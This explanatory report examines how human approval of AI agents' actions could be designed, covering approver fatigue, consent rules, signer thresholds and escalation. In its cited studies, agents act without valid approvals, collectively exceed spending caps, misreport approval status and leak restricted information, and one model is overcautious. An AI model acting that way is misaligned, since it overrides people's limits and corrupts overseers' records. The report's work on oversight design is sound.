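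Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotating people between tasks, and regular practice without AI. Employers could also plant errors to see whether approvers catch them, and treat a miss as a sign that someone needs rest or retraining. They acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results against staff. They also want to separate roles so that an overseer doesn't benefit when the agent's work is approved. That would rule out the marketing employee, but it would allow either a neutral engineer or the party at risk.

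The expected-loss rule may have an indirect advantage, because its reviewers stay in practice through their other work. A finance manager who occasionally approves a discount still spends most of the week on budgets, unlike someone whose whole job is answering an agent's requests.

### Would spreading the requests help?

If approval fatigue comes from answering too many requests, one remedy is to divide them among more people. Finance would review discounts and the privacy officer would review exports, so each person would get fewer requests. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that repeated requests can make review reflexive long before a failure reveals the problem, so a company shouldn't wait for an accident before reducing them.

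Anthropic's trial suggests that if the company's approvers all stayed as fresh as the testers were early in their sessions, they would block roughly 17% of dangerous commands instead of 5%. That would be a real improvement, but about five in six would still get through.

Hospital research also offers limited support for sending each person fewer requests. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a UK study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who received fewer than ten. The study relied on the nurses' own reports at a single point in time, and busier wards may have had both more alerts and more tired nurses.

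But dividing up the requests means the privacy officer has to stop other work to find out what a campaign is for, which the marketing employee already knows. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians reported fatigue from alerts that didn't fit their roles or arrived at the wrong moment. One described opening a patient's record for a specific purpose and having to deal with an alert about resuscitation instead. An export request that interrupts a privacy officer in the middle of a complaint could cause the same fatigue.

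The total number of requests may also rise. If an agent makes 60 requests a day and sends a third of them to two parties, people have to answer 80. Spreading requests across people is most likely to help when each person receives only those that concern their own work, with enough explanation to judge them. It would probably do harm if the agent sent everyone with a stake a slightly different version of the same request, since the clinicians Ancker and colleagues studied responded less when more of their reminders were repeats.

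The company could first cut the number of requests by having a machine check every action and sending people only the few that could cause a large loss. But approvers might then assume the machine had already found any fault, as the students in Skitka's experiment tended to do. Telling approvers what the machine couldn't determine, such as whether the customers would accept a 1% chance of a leak, might at least give them a reason to think about it.

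### A trial that would settle it

No published trial appears to have varied what the approver of an agent's action stood to lose. Researchers could do this fairly easily by repeating Anthropic's trial with testers randomly divided into three groups. Approving the dangerous command would take £40 from the tester's own £60 bonus in the first group, £40 from another participant's bonus in the second, and nothing from anyone in the third. In the first two groups, refusing a harmless command would take £2 from the same bonus, so that testers couldn't protect the money by refusing everything.

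Half of each group would spend an hour learning about the project beforehand, which would separate the effect of having something to lose from the effect of knowing the work. The researchers would randomly place the dangerous command either early or after 50 prompts, to see whether testers with something to lose stay careful for longer. To tell whether testers were reviewing more carefully or just refusing more commands, the researchers would count the harmless commands they refused as well as the dangerous ones they caught, and record whether they opened the relevant files.

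The trial would need about 535 people in each of three groups, or roughly 1,600 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 13.6% to 20% in the share of dangerous commands blocked. Anthropic's 1,053 testers would have been almost enough for two groups, so giving half of them something to lose would have provided much of the evidence needed to answer the question.

Losing a bonus is still only a rough stand-in for losing a project. A follow-up could pair developers and have each review an agent's actions on a copy of their own project and a copy of their partner's. They would know their own project better, but the results from the briefed and unbriefed testers would suggest how much of any difference between the two reviews came from that knowledge.

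The expected-loss rule would have support as a safety measure if testers with their own money at stake caught more dangerous commands than testers with someone else's at stake, without refusing many more harmless ones. If those two groups did equally well and both did better than the third group, the company could get the same benefit by choosing any competent approver and telling them who would be hurt. If only the hour of preparation helped, the company should choose approvers for what they know.

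## Actions that affect several parties, or people who cannot be asked

An approver chosen for their expertise will usually understand only one part of the mailing, so the company needs a rule for combining several people's answers. It also has to decide who answers on behalf of the 40,000 customers who will never see a request.

### Combining the answers

The simplest rule is to ask only the party with the most to lose. For the mailing, the agent would ask the customers' proxy. It would wait for only one answer, but nobody would check the discount, which accounts for 43% of the expected loss.

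Requiring everyone's consent closes that gap. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, calls this "all-of" authority and makes it the default. Its example is a purchase that needs the requester's authorisation, a manager's approval and finance's release of the money. Under "any-of" authority, one qualified person can approve alone, so a finance manager who was happy with the discount could approve sending 40,000 people's details to another company. *SARC* treats any-of as unsafe unless the designer declares it openly and specifies who qualifies.

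Farzulla (2026), in *The Axiom of Consent*, gives each party a weight according to its stake. An action is authorised if

total stake of those who consent ≥ θ × total stake of everyone affected

The axiom sets θ at 1, so everyone with a stake must agree. Farzulla treats lower thresholds as relaxations of the principle. If stakes are measured by expected losses, the customers hold 57%. Their agreement is therefore enough when θ is one half, so the agent in effect asks only the party with the most to lose. At two-thirds, the customers and finance must both agree, but marketing needn't. At 1, the weights no longer matter, because marketing can block the mailing over its £100 just as the customers can over their £8,000. The formula also needs a complete list of parties. If the agent overlooks the customers, finance holds 98% of the remaining stake and can authorise the export alone at almost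 any threshold.

A company can instead list the combinations of people whose approval is enough. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, call these combinations qualified signer sets. A group can authorise an action if it includes every member of at least one set. For a $100 expense claim, a rule of "any two of three managers" creates three sets of two people. The "authority cut" is the size of the smallest set Q that can authorise action x:

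κ(x) = min |Q|

The cut is the number of signers an attacker would have to corrupt to get a false claim approved, assuming that each signer controls their own credentials and that honest signers don't approve false claims. It is one if a single signature is enough and two under the two-of-three rule. If the finance manager and the privacy officer share a login, the cut under the two-of-three rule falls to one.

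The cut doesn't depend on whose interests the signers protect. "Any two of marketing, finance and privacy" has a cut of two, yet it would let marketing and finance export the customers' details over the privacy officer's objection. A better policy would require approval from both the finance manager or their deputy and the privacy officer or their deputy. Four pairs could then give approval, each with one person to check the discount and another to check the export.

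Giving the privacy officer a veto protects the customers only if the officer, as their proxy, responds in time. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) proposes a rule that rejects a change if any veto-holder rejects it or if total rejections reach a limit. Otherwise, the rule approves the change once it has enough approvals and escalates it if it doesn't. Suppose two approvals are enough and the privacy officer is on holiday. If marketing and finance approve the export, it goes ahead without the officer's review. Requiring the officer's signature would prevent this, because the export could not proceed until the officer signed.

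Ordinary software, rather than an AI model, should count the signatures. In tests by Zhu and colleagues with invalid approvals, the models Nemotron and Llama requested the protected action in 52.1% and 54.2% of trials. The software in front of the tool blocked all of those requests. Models can also be too cautious. Under a two-of-three rule, Claude Sonnet 5 requested the action in only 0.8% of the cases in which the claim behind it was true. Counting signatures correctly can't establish that the signers were right, because two people can validly sign a false claim.

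The company could also give each part of the mailing one owner. Finance would approve the discount, and the customers' proxy would approve the export. Each would answer a narrow question they understand, so this rule suits the mailing best, provided the agent runs nothing until both agree. If the export ran first and finance then refused the discount, the customers' details would have left the company for a campaign that never happened.

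*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same problem with a restaurant booking. An agent gives the user's address to one restaurant, fails to get a table and tries another, but the first restaurant still has the address. Some actions also cannot be split into parts. Restarting a service that two teams rely on is a single action, so both teams would have to answer the same question.

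### How many consents are worth having

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analysed this choice in their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. In the chapter that Econlib reproduces as *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they compare two kinds of cost that a group member can expect. One kind is external costs, the losses that other people's decisions impose on the member. These fall as more people are required to agree, and reach zero under unanimity, because nobody willingly accepts a loss they can block.

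The cost of deciding rises with the number of people who must agree, steeply so near unanimity. A group that needs only some of its members can turn to someone else when one asks for too much. If it needs everyone, each member can hold out for the entire gain. The best rule minimizes the sum of this cost and the harm that decisions do to people who did not agree to them. In *The Costs of Decision-Making* (Econlib), Buchanan and Tullock call the cost of deciding the only rational economic justification for accepting less than unanimity.

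In the mailing example, suppose each approver costs £150 in staff time, cuts the expected loss to their own side by 60%, and wrongly refuses 10% of harmless campaigns. Each wrong refusal costs the company the £20,000 the campaign would have been worth.

| Who must agree | Remaining expected loss | Cost of deciding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | £14,100 | £0 | £14,100 |
| Customers' proxy | £9,300 | £2,150 | £11,450 |
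| Proxy and finance | £5,700 | £4,100 | £9,800 |
| Proxy, finance and a marketing manager | £5,640 | £5,870 | £11,510 |

Adding finance is worthwhile because it has £6,000 at stake. Adding the marketing manager saves £60 and costs £1,770, mostly in good campaigns that never run. The figures are invented, and they somewhat overstate the cost of deciding because they treat every campaign as harmless when counting wrong refusals. But the total will usually fall and then rise like this if a few parties bear most of the loss.

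The table also differs from the theory, in which unanimity reduces external costs to zero because the people who would bear them can refuse. The customers in the table can't refuse, and they still face an expected loss of £3,200 after their proxy approves.

Buchanan and Tullock expected people to want a decision to require wider agreement when it could seriously harm them. Their example is a change to the permitted use of a piece of land, for which a town may require near-consensus among the neighbouring owners. By the same reasoning, an export that includes home addresses should require more consents than one with only email addresses. Buchanan and Tullock also had in mind people choosing a rule in advance for a whole class of decisions. The company should likewise set one rule in advance for all exports, because an agent that chose the rule for each export could pick the one most likely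 to get approval.

Getting all 40,000 customers to agree is unrealistic. Even if each independently had a 99.99% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them would agree is less than 2%.

### When several people check the same thing

Finance and the privacy officer look for different problems. A company might instead ask three people to check the same export, hoping one will notice what the others miss. Suppose each wrongly refuses 10% of harmless actions and catches 30% of bad ones, and their mistakes are independent.

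| Rule | Harmless actions blocked | Bad actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 10% | 30% |
| Three approvers, any one can approve | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| Three approvers, any two can approve | 2.8% | 21.6% |
| Three approvers, all must approve | 27.1% | 65.7% |
| The same three, each catching only 10% | 27.1% | 27.1% |

The two-of-three rule stops fewer bad actions than one approver working alone, because two people have to notice the fault. It protects well against a corrupt signer but poorly against inattention. Requiring all three to approve stops about 66% of bad actions but also blocks more than a quarter of harmless ones.

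The last row of the table shows what could happen if each approver relies on the other two. If sharing the duty cuts each person's catch rate from 30% to 10%, the three together stop 27% of bad actions, fewer than the 30% one careful reviewer stops. They also block 27% of harmless actions, so the company could do as well by refusing 27% of requests at random. Three approvers beat the careful reviewer only if each still catches more than about 11% and their mistakes are at least partly independent, which is unlikely if all three read the same misleading summary from the agent.

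Many hospitals have long required two nurses to check high-risk medicines. The introduction to *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes a study with 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines when one nurse checked and 2.12 when two did, a reduction of about 29%. The researchers questioned whether so small an effect mattered clinically. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found a similar 30% reduction in the risk of missed doses. But it cites a systematic review that found too little evidence that double-checking lowers error rates, partly because most studies hadn't established whether the two checks were independent.

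*Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, an audit of public and private hospitals, found that medication errors were less likely to have caused harm if staff had double-checked. This is a correlation, and wards that double-check may be more careful in other ways.

Many double checks are incomplete. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff who simulated giving a patient an opioid carried out a median of one of the seven items in the double check. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, notes that a recorded check may not have been independent, since one nurse may just confirm what the other has said. Reasons nurses skip the check include interruptions, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the risk is low.

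Critics of double-checking also argue that it diffuses responsibility, but these studies don't separate that effect from interruptions or a shortage of staff. Researchers would need to compare how the same nurses check alone and when they know a colleague will check too. Until somebody does, the fall from 30% to 10% is only an illustration. A company that asks each approver a different question can also easily guard against diffused responsibility by hiding the other approvers' answers from each one until they have replied.

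### Permitted actions that add up to a breach

Approvers who each follow the rules for their own part can still break a limit together. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, tested this in a simulated customer service department. Five agents with different roles could each pay a customer up to $20 in compensation without asking finance. A company handbook capped total compensation at $40 per customer per quarter, but no software enforced the cap.

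In one run, payments of $15, $20 and $5 brought the total to exactly $40. The billing agent then looked up the total and paid $10 more. The service recovery agent saw that the total was $50 and paid another $15, bringing it to $65. No payment needed approval under the $20 rule. The agents broke the cap this way in 47 of 60 runs, and all ten models tested did it at least once. When put under more pressure to meet performance targets, the agents paid more and checked the payment history less.

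The billing and service recovery agents already knew the total, so better information wouldn't have stopped them. Ma and colleagues had other agents diagnose the failure and change the workflow. The total then stayed within the cap in all 20 new runs. Those runs all used one model, so the result shows that a repair is possible, but not how well it would work elsewhere.

An approval threshold for exports has the same weakness, because ten agents could each make a small export without asking anyone. A running total for each party would catch this only if it counted every agent's exports. While a request is pending, the software should also reserve the requested amount from the remaining allowance, or two approvers could each approve an export that uses up the same remainder.

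Ma and colleagues also define a risk called responsibility diffusion, in which a required check has no clear owner and each participant's record points to somebody else. They didn't test it. It could easily occur with a split mailing if finance and the privacy officer each assumed that the other had checked the total number of recipients.

### Changes while approvals are coming in

Collecting several approvals takes time, and the facts can change before the last one arrives. Suppose the customers' proxy approves the export on Monday, marketing adds 5,000 names on Tuesday, and finance approves the discount on Wednesday. The company now has two approvals, but the proxy never agreed to the larger list.

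Bindschaedler and colleagues designed a system for guarding irreversible actions that stores the evidence the reviewer saw, the exact item they approved and the version of the policy in force. A separate component holds the credentials for the action and runs it only if the record matches. The researchers reconstructed such records from 271,035 past cases of code review, translation and writing assistance, which shows that the design is feasible but not that it works better in practice than ordinary approvals.

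Their design has one decision-maker per gate, so a company would have to extend it to cover approvals by several parties. The strictest extension would cancel every approval after any change. That is safe, but two approvers who each want small changes could keep cancelling each other's approvals. Tying each approval to the facts that matter to that approver would be more practical. The proxy's approval would depend on the names, columns and mailing service, and finance's on the discount and the number of recipients. Adding 5,000 names would cancel both, while correcting a spelling mistake in the email would cancel neither. Someone has to decide in advance which facts matter to whom, and a mistake there could let a stale approval through.

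An approval that expires after fifteen minutes, as in the UT Austin lecture's sample code, will usually lapse before a second person replies. A longer limit leaves more time for events that wouldn't appear in any record of the request, such as a security breach at the mailing service on Tuesday night, so the lecture's final check before execution should also cover such events.

Agents can also distort an approval as they pass it on. In another test by Ma and colleagues, a finance manager expressed tentative support for a discount that nobody had approved. Several agents then turned the discussion into summaries, records and an email to the customer. In 38 of 150 runs, the final email misstated whether the company had approved the discount or had even submitted it for approval. Each approver should therefore record their answer directly in the approval system, so that no agent has to report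 it.

### Speaking for people who cannot answer

Some affected people are easy to ask. In one example from a draft protocol for escalating agents' requests, a hotel's agent needs a returning guest's stored preferences, but the guest's consent has expired. The system blocks access and asks the guest to renew consent. The guest is known and reachable, and the decision concerns only their own data. Most customers in the mailing are also known and reachable, but the list is long, some addresses will be out of date, and a leak could also hurt people who share a home with a customer and aren't on any list. Jenkins and colleagues, whose paper reports on a workshop of 30 experts, ask but don't answer whose consent should govern effects on bystanders who have never dealt with the agent.

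A proxy approver such as a privacy officer can answer within hours and understands the risks better than most customers. But the officer works for the company, bears none of the loss, and may never hear from the people affected. Marketing should therefore not be able to overrule the officer's refusal, and the officer should see complaints and compensation claims from past exports.

A company can't always give the job to its data protection officer. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, that officer advises the company and monitors its use of data, and must not have other duties that create a conflict of interest. An officer who approved exports would later be monitoring their own approvals.

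Customers could at least help set the proxy's instructions. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) suggests that the people affected by an AI system could choose minimum requirements that it must meet before they authorise it. Multi-winner voting, which fills several places at once, could select a small set of requirements that represents different groups fairly. Customers might require that exports leave out phone numbers and that any mailing firm pay compensation for leaks. The proxy would then check each export against these requirements. The paper also argues for a separate authorisation for each use, so agreeing to a newsletter wouldn't cover a discount campaign.

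A vote or a survey works badly for unusual needs. If the company asked 400 customers at random, it would have a 1% chance of reaching the one who is hiding from a violent former partner. That customer needs a way to mark their own record so that no export includes it, whatever the majority prefers.

Advance notice offers something similar to everyone. The company could email customers a week before the export, name the mailing firm and let them opt out. An objection would only remove that customer from the list, so nobody could block the campaign to demand a share of the profits. If 2% opted out, the company would lose about £400 of the campaign's £20,000 value. When a company can exclude individuals from an action, advance notice comes closer to individual consent than any proxy can, and costs very little.

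Notice isn't the same as consent. Many customers won't open the email, and others won't see why it matters. Farzulla warns against treating a lack of resistance as agreement, since people may have no way out or may stand to lose something by objecting. The company should therefore give notice in addition to getting the proxy's approval, not instead of it. Notice is also useless when the company can't exempt individual customers from an effect, such as the closure of a shared service, or can't identify the people affected.

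A right to challenge an action afterwards can help people whom nobody identified in advance. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that contracts for high-value commitments name an arbitrator, set standards of evidence and allow a period for cancellation. This could work well for the wrong discount, which the company might correct before many people had used it. It helps much less with a leak, because an arbitrator cannot retrieve the contact details. Shi and DiFranzo's audit found that public documents about agents seldom describe a clear way to challenge an action.

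The people affected can still notice mistakes that professionals miss. In the hospital audit, patients and families helped detect about one in ten medication errors. Customers who receive an odd offer, or an email from a firm they have never heard of, could be just as useful if the message showed who had sent it and where to complain. A complaint that came too late to stop one export could still prevent the next.

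### What a request gives away

Asking someone for permission reveals the plan to them. Suppose a manager asks an agent to remove 30 employees' access to the building on Friday because the company is about to make them redundant. The employees have the most to lose, but asking them for approval would reveal the redundancies. Similarly, if an employee asks an agent to book an interview with a rival firm, the agent could reveal the job search by asking the employee's manager to approve the afternoon off.

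A request can reveal a lot even without any details. Jenkins and colleagues point out that an agent's actions can leak information even when no sensitive data is shared. In one of their examples, the deliveries a pet-care assistant schedules could show that nobody is home. Refusing a request doesn't undo the disclosure, because the approver has already read the request.

In some cases, asking the party at risk would defeat the purpose of the action. If an employee wants to send evidence of fraud to a regulator, the person with the largest expected loss is probably the fraudster, who should not be asked for permission. The expected-loss rule needs exceptions that let an independent office approve reports to regulators and investigations, and the company has to write them before anyone needs them.

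If a task involves ordinary private plans, the system should warn the requester before it contacts anyone. It could name the proposed approver, list what that person would learn, and let the requester withdraw the task. Withdrawing would leave the action blocked, so the requester couldn't use privacy to avoid approval.

The system can also limit what the approver sees. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes "selective disclosure", in which an agent proves that an account has sufficient funds without revealing the balance. Similarly, the customers' proxy might receive proof that an export contains no phone numbers and goes to an approved firm, without learning about a product that marketing hasn't announced. This works for facts that software can verify. But the approver needs to see the exact effect of an action, and a proxy who sees only a few certified facts can't notice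 a danger that nobody thought to check for. A proxy who sees everything under a duty of confidentiality will often be the better choice.

Answers can reveal confidential information too. If the privacy officer refuses the export because one customer is hiding from a former partner, marketing doesn't need to know the reason. Ma and colleagues tested a related case in which an employee's assistant asked a specialist agent a planning question. Restricted information reached the employee in 70 of 90 runs. The specialist could have asked what the employee had permission to see, but never did. The privacy officer could tell marketing only to remove certain rows, and keep the reason in a record that only the privacy office can open.

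### When nobody replies

When an approver misses a request, the system can refuse the action, keep waiting or pass the request on. *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), which also contains the hotel example, combines these options in one procedure. It is an Internet-Draft by a single named author, dated 5 September 2026. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, has not adopted it as a standard.

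Under the draft, the system contacts an ordered list of people and gives each at least 60 seconds to respond. When someone's time runs out, the system usually passes the request to the next person, whom it must notify within 30 seconds. If it can't deliver a message, it must move on immediately. Anyone who needs longer can extend their limit once. If everyone on the list runs out of time, the system suspends the action by default until a person resolves it. The company can choose to end the agent's session instead, but not to approve the action automatically at that point.

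The draft allows automatic approval when an individual's time to respond runs out, subject to a policy check, but not for actions the company has marked as high-value. Whether the export can be approved this way therefore depends on how the company marks it. A company that considered only its own money might not mark it as high-value, because the mailing costs little to send.

Sato lets whoever sets up the system choose the names on the list. Passing the request to a deputy with the same duty would be safer than passing it up the hierarchy, because a senior executive may not count the customers' losses as the privacy officer would. The draft also hides the list from the agent, which makes it harder for the agent to time a request to reach a lenient deputy.

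Lists of deputies matter even more when an action needs two approvals. If each person has an 80% chance of answering within the limit, finance and the customers' proxy will both answer in time in only 64% of cases. With three people on each list, the chance that both sides answer rises to about 98%. These figures assume that absences are independent, but in late December many people are away at the same time. The system should also contact both sides at once, because with four hours per person, two lists of three would take up to 12 hours in parallel and up to 24 hours one after the other.

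Suspending the action is a good default for a discount campaign, which can wait until Monday, but it can be a bad default when delay does harm. Suppose an agent finds that a server is leaking customer details and asks for approval to shut it down, but the team that relies on the server doesn't answer. Waiting protects that team while customers' details continue to leak. The company should decide in advance on a smaller step that the agent may take while it waits, such as disconnecting the server from the internet without deleting anything. The team could still lose a night's work, but it could restore the connection in the morning.

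Requests between companies are harder. If the agent's company requires human approval and the company that carries out the action doesn't, Sato's draft leaves open whether the second company must honour the requirement. It also doesn't specify how the second company would verify an approval it took no part in. For now, the two companies would have to settle both points in their contract.
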